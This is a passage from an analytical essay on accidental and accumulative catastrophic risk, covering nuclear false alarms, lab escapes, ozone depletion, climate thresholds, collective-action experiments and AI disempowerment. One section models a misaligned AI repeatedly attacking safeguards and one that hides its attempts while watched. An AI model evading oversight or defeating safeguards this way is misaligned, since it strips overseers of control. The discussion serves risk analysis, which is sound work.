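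Experts disagree in much the same way about the danger in January 1995, when Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the notice never reached the radar operators. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age because President Yeltsin had opened his nuclear briefcase. Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* reports that the Russian military insisted the incident showed the system stopping an alarm as it should.

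These incidents are better evidence that false alarms happen than that false alarms nearly caused wars, because in each case at least one safeguard held, and often several did. But the incidents happened in very different political conditions, and the remaining safeguards might have been weaker under other conditions. The 1979 alarm came at a time of tension but no immediate crisis. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether another one could set off a chain reaction, in which Soviet officers would see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it. One official gave no assurances and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

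### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues used this history to estimate the yearly probability that either the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each would pass the remaining stages and that leaders would then launch. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, they drew 10,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. The median estimate was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

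The range is so wide partly because the researchers had to estimate how likely leaders are to launch on a false alarm, which has never happened. For events with no recorded cases, they started by treating every probability as equally likely, then lowered the estimate for each time the event could have happened but didn't. If something has happened in none of n opportunities, this method gives it an average chance of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. After ten harmless alarms, for example, the average would still be 1 in 12. That may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it means that some of the estimated danger comes from a shortage of data.

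The results also depend on how the two countries behave in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods leaders would want evidence from both satellites and radar before launching, but that in a crisis either might be enough. They expect a crisis about once in 40 years, lasting two to four weeks. That averages about 14 hours a year, yet crises account for roughly half of the mean risk. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods, the median risk falls to 0.3% a year.

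This supports the second step of the argument. The number of failures needed for a war can fall suddenly, even if the technology stays the same, because frightened leaders demand less evidence. It can also rise again. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

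The exact figures are doubtful. The researchers treat false alarms as independent events that arrive at a constant rate, and apply American alarm data from 1977 to 1983 to both countries. If Podvig is right that Moscow would wait for explosions, much of the Russian half of the risk disappears. On the other hand, the researchers left out many ways the system could fail. RAND notes that the United States appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

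The absence of such a war so far doesn't narrow the range much, because even at 2% a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would be about 45%. But the differences within that range matter a great deal over a lifetime. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has argued for applying the methods of nuclear plant safety to deterrence, points out that if deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a nuclear war would more likely than not occur during the lifetime of a child born today.

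The first step of the argument therefore needs correcting, because protection from accidents depends on the effort still needed when the mistake happens, which can be tiny even for a weapon that cost billions. Cheaper weapons could still make accidents more likely by increasing the number of owners, especially if the new owners can't afford two independent sets of sensors.

### When the calculation is wrong

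Scientists can also cause an accident by doing exactly what they planned, if they have misunderstood what will happen. Safeguards give little protection here, because the people who design them share the misunderstanding.

The standard example is Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air. The reaction could spread only if the burning air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Emil Konopinski showed that this couldn't happen.

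Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its conclusion that the losses to radiation exceed the gains at every temperature. The only feature the three found disquieting was that the margin shrinks as the air gets hotter. At the worst point, losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration, and even then another form of energy loss would have widened the margin.

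In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds these arguments convincing, but points out that the report neither estimates the risk nor gives enough information to derive an estimate. The report describes further work as "highly desirable", because its argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis. A story later circulated that the project's leaders were willing to accept odds of about three in a million. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number.

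A very small risk estimate is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Doing the same calculation more precisely wouldn't help, but an independent argument would, as would evidence from nature. For example, cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years at energies higher than those of particle accelerators.

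Such a mistake occurred in the Castle Bravo test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 that the scientists had treated as almost inert, producing tritium, a fusion fuel. Bostrom notes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they had counted on. The plans for fallout and for protecting the test equipment both depended on the expected yield, so one error undermined both. That error, a factor of 2.5, was larger than the smallest margin in the ignition report.

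That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1.6 applies to a temperature that no planned bomb could reach. Showing that a process is impossible is also much easier than predicting how strongly a new bomb will explode. Before the first test in 1945, predictions of the yield ranged from zero to 45 kilotons, according to Frankel and colleagues, and the actual yield was about 21.

Nuclear testing produced many surprises. An underwater test at Bikini in 1946 sent a radioactive mist over the target fleet. Nobody had expected this, so the navy had made no plans for decontamination. In 1962 an explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Honolulu, about 1,500 kilometres away. It also filled the radiation belts around the Earth with electrons, which disabled satellites over the following months.

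Bostrom calls the imaginary case in which the ignition calculation was the wrong one "Castle Bravissimo". He doesn't consider it a clear example of Type-0, his category for purely accidental devastation. Type-0 requires bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, and fear of a German bomb might have driven the decision to proceed. It also requires a technology with a hidden risk that makes devastation the default outcome of discovering the technology.

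Few realistic accidents meet this definition. False alarms are dangerous mainly because rivals keep weapons ready to fire, which is a coordination failure. An accident that becomes likely only after thousands of operations may not qualify either, since devastation isn't the default result of discovering the technology. The argument about effort mostly concerns risks that accumulate over repeated operations, so it could be right even if no Type-0 technology exists.

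### Laboratory escapes

Another difficulty for the argument is Nielsen's point that people find dangerous designs by directed search and hardly ever by chance. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, so nobody will type a deadly one by mistake.

This is a strong reason to doubt that people will stumble on a catastrophic design at random, even when making one takes little effort. But an accident can also release something that was developed deliberately. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. Once a large programme had made the spores, releasing them took little more than a missing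 filter and a failure to tell people about it.

Researchers doing directed work can also find something dangerous while looking for something else. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to sterilize mice made mousepox more lethal. They added a gene for an immune signalling molecule to the virus, expecting a stronger antibody response, but the new virus killed mice that normally resist the disease.

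Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. A contagious virus can cause widespread harm with much less human effort because it copies itself. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza normally mutates every year, but this virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950, so it had very probably been kept frozen. Researchers still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a trial of a poorly weakened live vaccine. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths, far short of a catastrophe, and most older people already had some immunity.

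After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In the Beijing case, researchers had apparently worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they wrongly believed they had killed. That one error made all the stricter precautions seem unnecessary. The infection spread beyond the laboratory and killed one person before health workers contained it. It is still disputed whether the COVID-19 pandemic also began with a laboratory accident.

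Routine reports give some idea of how often smaller failures happen. American government scientists counted 727 reports of lost or released dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010. These incidents led to 11 infections of laboratory workers, none of which spread to anyone else. Eleven cases are too few to establish that spread is rare. If each infection had a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none. The counts also combine pathogens that spread easily with others that barely spread, and laboratories may not notice or report every failure.

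These cases support the argument more strongly for contagious pathogens than for any other technology. Somebody still has to collect or create the dangerous organism, but after that a single infected worker may be enough to start an outbreak. If more laboratories become able to do such work, it will be done more often, and there is no obvious reason to expect new laboratories to be as careful as the old ones.

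### Whether practice makes dangerous work safer

The third step of the argument assumes that more operations bring more accidents, but they might instead bring experience that makes each operation safer. In the calculation at the start, if that experience halves the chance of an accident in each operation, doubling the number of operations leaves the yearly risk unchanged.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that a commercial airline passenger's risk of dying in a crash or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That 39-fold drop outpaced the growth in passenger numbers, which was less than tenfold, so total deaths fell.

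The sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to doubt that every industry can do this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent them. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to step in. Extra safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity, as with the angle of the Soviet satellites.

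Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to have avoided such accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They found that these organizations trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings, kept spare people and equipment, and let junior staff stop an operation when they saw a problem. They believed good organization could make up for a dangerous design.

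The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Perrow claimed that accidents were inevitable over a long enough period, which is compatible with a very low yearly rate. It is more useful to ask whether an industry can learn fast enough. Aviation could learn from thousands of crashes, and it had investigators who published the causes, few manufacturers, and pilots whose own lives were at risk. An industry whose first serious accident might kill a billion people would have to learn from near misses alone.

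Operators of nuclear warning systems have had to learn in this way, with mixed results. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD began warning everyone concerned before connecting its test computer to the live system. It had launched fighters during that alarm but did not during the next one, in June 1980. But the second alarm had a different cause, which those changes did not address. The political scientist Scott Sagan treats both alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the design of the system, which they had persuaded themselves was foolproof.

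Experience will probably keep the accident rate down where a few well-funded organizations do the dangerous work and share what they learn. It seems much less likely to help when the work becomes easy enough for thousands of newcomers to do, because each of them starts with no experience. How governments respond to accidents also affects how much anybody learns from them.

### When the system supplies the effort

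In all these cases people or nature supplied the effort, and the mistake only released it. A sufficiently capable AI system might supply the effort itself. If its makers gave it a goal slightly different from the one they intended, it could plan, gather resources and get around obstacles to achieve it. A resulting catastrophe would be an accident, because no human intended it, but it could involve as much sustained and coordinated work as a war. This is roughly Ord's worry about machines with goals at odds with ours.

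An AI system that could make a vast effort on its own would be an exception to the first step of the argument, because the need for such an effort would no longer rule out an accident. Nielsen's point about directed search would not be reassuring either, because the system could do the searching.

It also wouldn't make sense to multiply the chances of independent failures if a system is trying to get past the safeguards, because it can attempt each one repeatedly. If each of the five safeguards from the start fails 1% of the time, a random slip gets past all five in one operation out of 10 billion. A system that could make 500 attempts at each safeguard would have about a 97% chance of defeating all five.

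This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose instead that the system can try as often as it likes, but that people shut it down as soon as they catch it:

| Chance of catching each failed attempt | Chance that the system gets past all five safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 3% |
| 10% | about 1 in 150,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 330 million |

Nobody knows how likely a capable AI system is to have such a goal, or whether its attempts would be independent of each other. A system that understood people were watching it might wait for a better opportunity instead of making attempts they could catch.

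## Catastrophe from many small harms that add up

In some disasters, millions of people would each do too little damage to matter alone, but the total would be intolerable. Such a disaster would have no single moment when something goes wrong, unlike a nuclear launch or the escape of a virus.

The accumulation of small harms differs from the growth of an arsenal, although both can take decades. Nuclear stockpiles grew for forty years, but this increased only the capacity for destruction, because warheads in storage destroy nothing. Pollution does damage as it builds up, so people may notice the early damage and stop. But stopping doesn't remove the pollution already in the air, whereas a government can avoid the harm from its missiles entirely by never firing them.

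### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Around 1930, chemists developed gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. They seemed ideal because they don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. The CFCs from a single can of deodorant did no measurable harm.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it soon becomes free again after each reaction. Scientists expected a slow loss of ozone around the world. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within about five years, but other uses kept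 growing.

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models had left out reactions on the icy clouds of the polar winter that turn chlorine into much more destructive forms. The damage over Antarctica did not grow smoothly with the steady buildup of chlorine.

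Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century, while an expedition to Antarctica was still confirming that chlorine caused the ozone hole. They later tightened the treaty to an almost complete phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, consider essential to its success. A country that would lose more from the trade restrictions than it gains by free riding will want to join as long as it expects others to. It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from selling substitutes.

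The ozone layer is recovering slowly. An international scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Governments agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the first warning, but full recovery is expected to come about ninety years after that warning. NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. That would have been a disaster far larger than people buying spray deodorant could have expected, though it is unclear whether it would have killed 15% of humanity.

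### Warming and its tipping points

Greenhouse warming also comes from many small contributions that add up, but the activities that cause it are much harder to give up. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 430 today. In 2025 the UN estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. A 2022 review led by David Armstrong McKay put Greenland's tipping point at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8°C to 3°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. For the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards, the review's estimate was 4°C, with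 a range of 1.4°C to 8°C.

Passing a tipping point need not cause sudden harm. The same review estimated that Greenland's ice would take at least a thousand years to melt and probably much longer, while the Atlantic current might collapse within decades.

Scientists have not identified a threshold for dangerous climate change at 2°C, though governments often treat it as one, as Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) point out in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They cite one estimate that the limit for preserving the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is now well inside that range, and nobody knows whether it has passed the limit.

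Bostrom's example of a civilization-destroying danger is a hypothetical "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases as it really is and temperatures rise by 15°C or 20°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases might build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. He adds that we might also have to assume that geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, is infeasible. It's mildly reassuring that he has to change so much, though the real climate could still turn out to be more sensitive than the central estimates.

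### Why ordinary motives are enough

"Worse global warming" is Bostrom's example of a Type-2b vulnerability. Rare individuals might release a deadly pathogen, but warming becomes serious only when most people contribute to it. If only one person in a million drove a car, cars would not warm the planet. The motives behind the harm must therefore be widely shared, such as the desire for money or convenience.

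Drivers have almost no selfish reason to burn less petrol. Burning 50 litres releases about 115 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If each tonne does $200 of damage, the total is about $23. If that is divided equally among eight billion people, the driver's share is about three billionths of a dollar. Drivers might still cut back because they care about other people.

Countries face a milder version of the same problem. A country that suffers 2% of the world's climate damage gets only 2% of the benefit of its own emissions cuts but pays their full cost. Preventive policing would not solve this, because governments would first have to agree to forbid something most of their citizens do every day.

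### Games in which a group can lose everything

The prospect of a sudden catastrophe might change these incentives, because someone whose contribution decides whether everybody loses has a selfish reason to make it. Experimenters have tested this with real money.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If the account fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

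With a 90% risk of loss, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one did, and at 10% none did. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The failures at 10% were therefore sensible, but at 90% half of the groups failed even though they knew the target and would have done better by reaching it.

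Barrett and Dannenberg tested how people act when they don't know exactly where the threshold is. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

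With a known threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought only 77, too few to give any protection. These players had proposed an average target of 166 chips and together pledged about 158, but 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged.

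The arithmetic explains why. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, a player who buys the last 15 pays €6 and avoids losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and receives the 5-cent payment, but the chip costs €1. All ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group would be better off if everyone bought more, even though each player has an incentive to leave the buying to others.

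A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range:

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | about €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
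| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

By this calculation, buying a chip is in a player's own interest only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. The results fit this prediction well. Estimates of climate thresholds are much less precise than that.

In reality, scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues simulated this with Milinski's game, using 240 people and an uncertain threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. If it had been at the midpoint of $120, three of the ten groups given no new information would have succeeded, compared with four of ten given the wider range and seven of ten given the narrower one. With so few groups, the difference between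 three and seven could be chance, though the narrower range clearly raised contributions. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 needed to guarantee safety, which would have cost each player $22.

### What the games leave out

The players were students with a few dozen euros at stake, and governments may not behave the same way. Countries differ enormously in wealth and in how much they have to lose, and they negotiate for decades. The players also suffered the loss themselves within the hour, whereas much of the harm from warming will fall on people not yet born. In that respect the games probably make cooperation look too easy.

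In another respect, the games make cooperation look too hard. Players could not punish anyone who broke a pledge or find ways to lower the cost of contributing. The Montreal Protocol succeeded without a known threshold because governments could restrict trade and companies could develop substitutes. Cheaper solar panels and batteries may similarly do more for the climate than fear of a tipping point.

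Players in these games also knew the odds, while nobody knows the true odds for the climate. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews related experiments and finds that people generally cooperate less when they don't know the threshold. It finds mixed evidence on whether hiding the odds as well reduces cooperation further.

The games are therefore better evidence about incentives than about what governments will do. They show that people who agree a disaster is coming, want to prevent it, and promise to help can still fail for reasons other than ignorance or malice.

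### Accumulative risk from AI

Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilization. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots spread, and governments dealing with crises at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

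One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as the coronavirus pandemic did. This makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, because survivors of even a very severe one might rebuild over centuries.

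Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis in her commentary *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Before the crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures caused little trouble and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb shocks.

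Vredenburgh also explains why a cautionary rule that forbids anything with a substantial chance of extreme harm might never apply. Regulators who judge each new AI system separately will approve it, because it adds so little risk and offers such clear benefits. They might stop if they judged all the systems together. The rule leaves open which way to judge them, and she expects that politicians will usually prefer the shorter-term view.

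### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower path to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to keep them running. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do these jobs better, that need disappears, and people lose much of their influence.

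If people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, each loss could make the others worse. Companies that replace their workers with AI outcompete those that don't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, which may make the change seem natural. This could happen without anyone wanting it or any AI system seeking power. At some point, people might be unable to take back control even if they all wanted to.

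This would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the loss were permanent, but it might never reach Bostrom's lower threshold. It could begin without any deaths, and world output could grow rapidly throughout. Someone watching for mass deaths or an economic collapse could miss it.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured how often real conversations with an AI system had the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. The highest rate, about 8%, was in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. These figures concern individuals and give little indication of whether humans are losing control of institutions.

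### Whether slow harm leaves time to correct course

Slow harm gives people time to respond, which is perhaps the best reason to worry less about it. The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a sudden takeover might become obvious only when it was too late, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it developed and use AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing power, they would also have a very strong incentive to stop it.

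The post also objects that people who lose their wages could still own the companies and computers that produce the income, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This might leave a small elite with nearly all the power, but that elite would still be human. Its members would be few enough to negotiate with each other, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. The post estimates that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

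In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even if everybody had a fully aligned AI representative, they wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. The threshold games partly support this, since the players understood their situation perfectly well. But they played anonymously and couldn't make binding agreements, and a few powerful leaders with good advisers might do much better.

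Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that both theories treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. Yet people do resist, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that countries with very different institutions would all lose control in the same way.

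The machine-breakers are an awkward example because they had little lasting effect. Strikes have often worked better, but they work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. The ozone case is also less reassuring than it looks. Thinning ozone did not weaken the governments that had to respond, so they were as capable in 1987 as in 1974. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the ability to respond as the need to respond grew, so having more time would help only if people used it early.

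### Whether the collapse still needs a sudden trigger

Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk includes a triggering event. In her story, that event is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster in any society. The attack may therefore seem to be the real danger, which would make the story one of decisive catastrophe after a long build-up.

The size of shock a society can survive matters as much as the size of the shocks it faces. Suppose that at first only a once-in-a-thousand-years shock could cause a collapse, so the annual risk is 0.1%. Over twenty years, small harms weaken the society until a once-in-fifty-years shock would be enough, which raises the annual risk to 2%. If the risk grew by the same percentage each year, the chance of a collapse during those twenty years would be only about 12%. Most societies on this path would therefore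 not have collapsed by the end, even though their annual risk had risen twentyfold.

In this case the collapse is abrupt, but most of the risk comes from the gradual build-up of harms before it. Preventing one cyberattack would help only until another shock came. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks came to rely on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, to find weaknesses before they led to a crisis. Vredenburgh thinks researchers still need to develop something similar for society's vulnerability to AI.

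## Whether a slow or a fast crossing carries more total risk

A slow crossing gives people more time to prepare for transition risks but adds years of state risk. Which effect is larger depends on how defences develop and how quickly the danger grows when they fall behind, and people rarely spell out their assumptions about either.

### A toy model of the response lag

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. Destructive capability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over T years and then stays at 1. Defences follow the same path after a response lag of ten years. The gap between the two curves is the capability that society can't yet defend against.

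In a 40-year crossing, the gap widens to 0.25 over the first ten years, stays there for thirty, and closes over the next ten. In a 2-year crossing, it reaches 1 after two years, stays there for eight, and closes over the next two.

Suppose the yearly hazard is 1% times the gap. The total risk is then about 9.5%, whatever the speed of the crossing. Each level of capability goes undefended for exactly ten years, so the area between the curves is always the same, and a slower crossing spreads it over more years.

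Now suppose the hazard is 1% times the square of the gap, perhaps because society copes fairly well with small gaps and badly with large ones. A gap of 0.25 is a sixteenth as dangerous as a gap of 1, but lasts about four times as long. A 40-year crossing carries a total risk of about 2.3%, compared with about 8.9% for a 2-year crossing.

The opposite is also possible. If an attacker needs only one weakness, a small gap may be nearly as dangerous as a large one, and slowness makes things worse:

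| Yearly hazard | 2-year crossing | 10-year crossing | 40-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% × gap² | 8.9% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| 1% × gap | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% × square root of gap | 10.1% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| 1% whenever there is any gap | 11.3% | 18.1% | 39.3% |

There could also be a sharp threshold. If society can handle any gap up to 0.5 but faces a 1% annual hazard above that, any crossing shorter than 20 years carries a 9.5% risk, and longer ones carry none. Slowing a 2-year crossing to 15 years would not reduce the risk, but slowing it to 21 years would eliminate it.

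Nobody has measured how the danger changes with the gap for any real technology. The earlier calculation for attacks with many steps gives some reason to expect it to rise steeply as the gap grows, but a pathogen that needs only one release suggests the reverse.

### Defences that come late or never

The basic model assumes that people start building defences as soon as the danger begins to grow, which favours slow crossings. Suppose instead that nobody starts until the technology does visible harm, at a capability of 0.5. Defences against everything up to that level then arrive together ten years later, and defences against higher levels follow ten years behind capability, as before.

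A slow danger now spends a long time growing before anybody works on it. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, the 40-year crossing becomes the more dangerous one, at 13.9% against 9.7% for the 2-year crossing. If the hazard is proportional to the square of the gap, the slow crossing is still safer, but by much less than before. The table shows this case and two others, all with the squared gap:

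| Assumption | 2-year crossing | 20-year crossing | 40-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences follow ten years behind | 8.9% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobody starts until visible harm | 9.3% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Defences never arrive (first century only) | 62.7% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Background hazard of 0.2% a year until defences are complete | 11.1% | 9.7% | 11.6% |

If defences never arrive, a catastrophe is eventually certain whether the crossing is slow or fast. The 40-year crossing avoids the equivalent of about 25 years at the full hazard, which has some value for the people who live through those years, but it has no advantage after that.

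The last row adds a constant background hazard from other dangers, such as nuclear war, which ends when the new protective technology matures. A slower crossing prolongs exposure to this hazard because the world waits longer for protection. The safest crossing takes about 18 years, though crossings a few years shorter or longer carry nearly the same total risk. The 2-year and 40-year crossings are equally risky if the background hazard is about 0.19% a year, and the 2-year crossing is safer if the hazard is higher.

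Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, spread evenly over the years, is close to that figure. But he attributes most of it to new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, which in this model are part of the risk of the crossing. His estimate of the background risk alone would be much lower, which favours the slower crossing.

### Why faster growth might lower lifetime risk

So far we have assumed a response lag of ten years, however fast the crossing. But defenders may speed up too if they use the same technology as attackers. Suppose the lag is always a quarter of the crossing time. With the squared gap, the 40-year crossing still carries a risk of 2.3%, but the 2-year crossing carries about 0.1%, because the same events happen twenty times faster and people spend a twentieth as long in danger.

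This is the basic idea behind the best-known economic argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced technology is. A given level of technology, A, may bring dangers, such as widespread skill at engineering pathogens, and protections, such as quick vaccines. If the hazard at that level is δ(A), and technology passes through it at speed v, the total hazard is

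X = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA.

Doubling the speed at which people move through some range of technology halves the time they spend there, and so halves the risk they face in it. This would lower the total risk over the whole of history, even though people alive at the time might see the hazard rising faster than before and conclude that the acceleration was making things worse.

Stopping is the worst option in this model, because the hazard would never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

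The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. Otherwise, the total hazard is infinite and speed makes no difference to long-run survival. The second is that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the second assumption fails. The hazard is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. The divisor represents policies and safety tools that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If A grows like the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and humanity might survive. If A grows like time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

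The disagreement is partly about whether defences improve as time passes or as technology advances. AI could speed up vaccine design, but it's harder to see how it would speed up treaty negotiations as much.

### Safety as something rich societies buy

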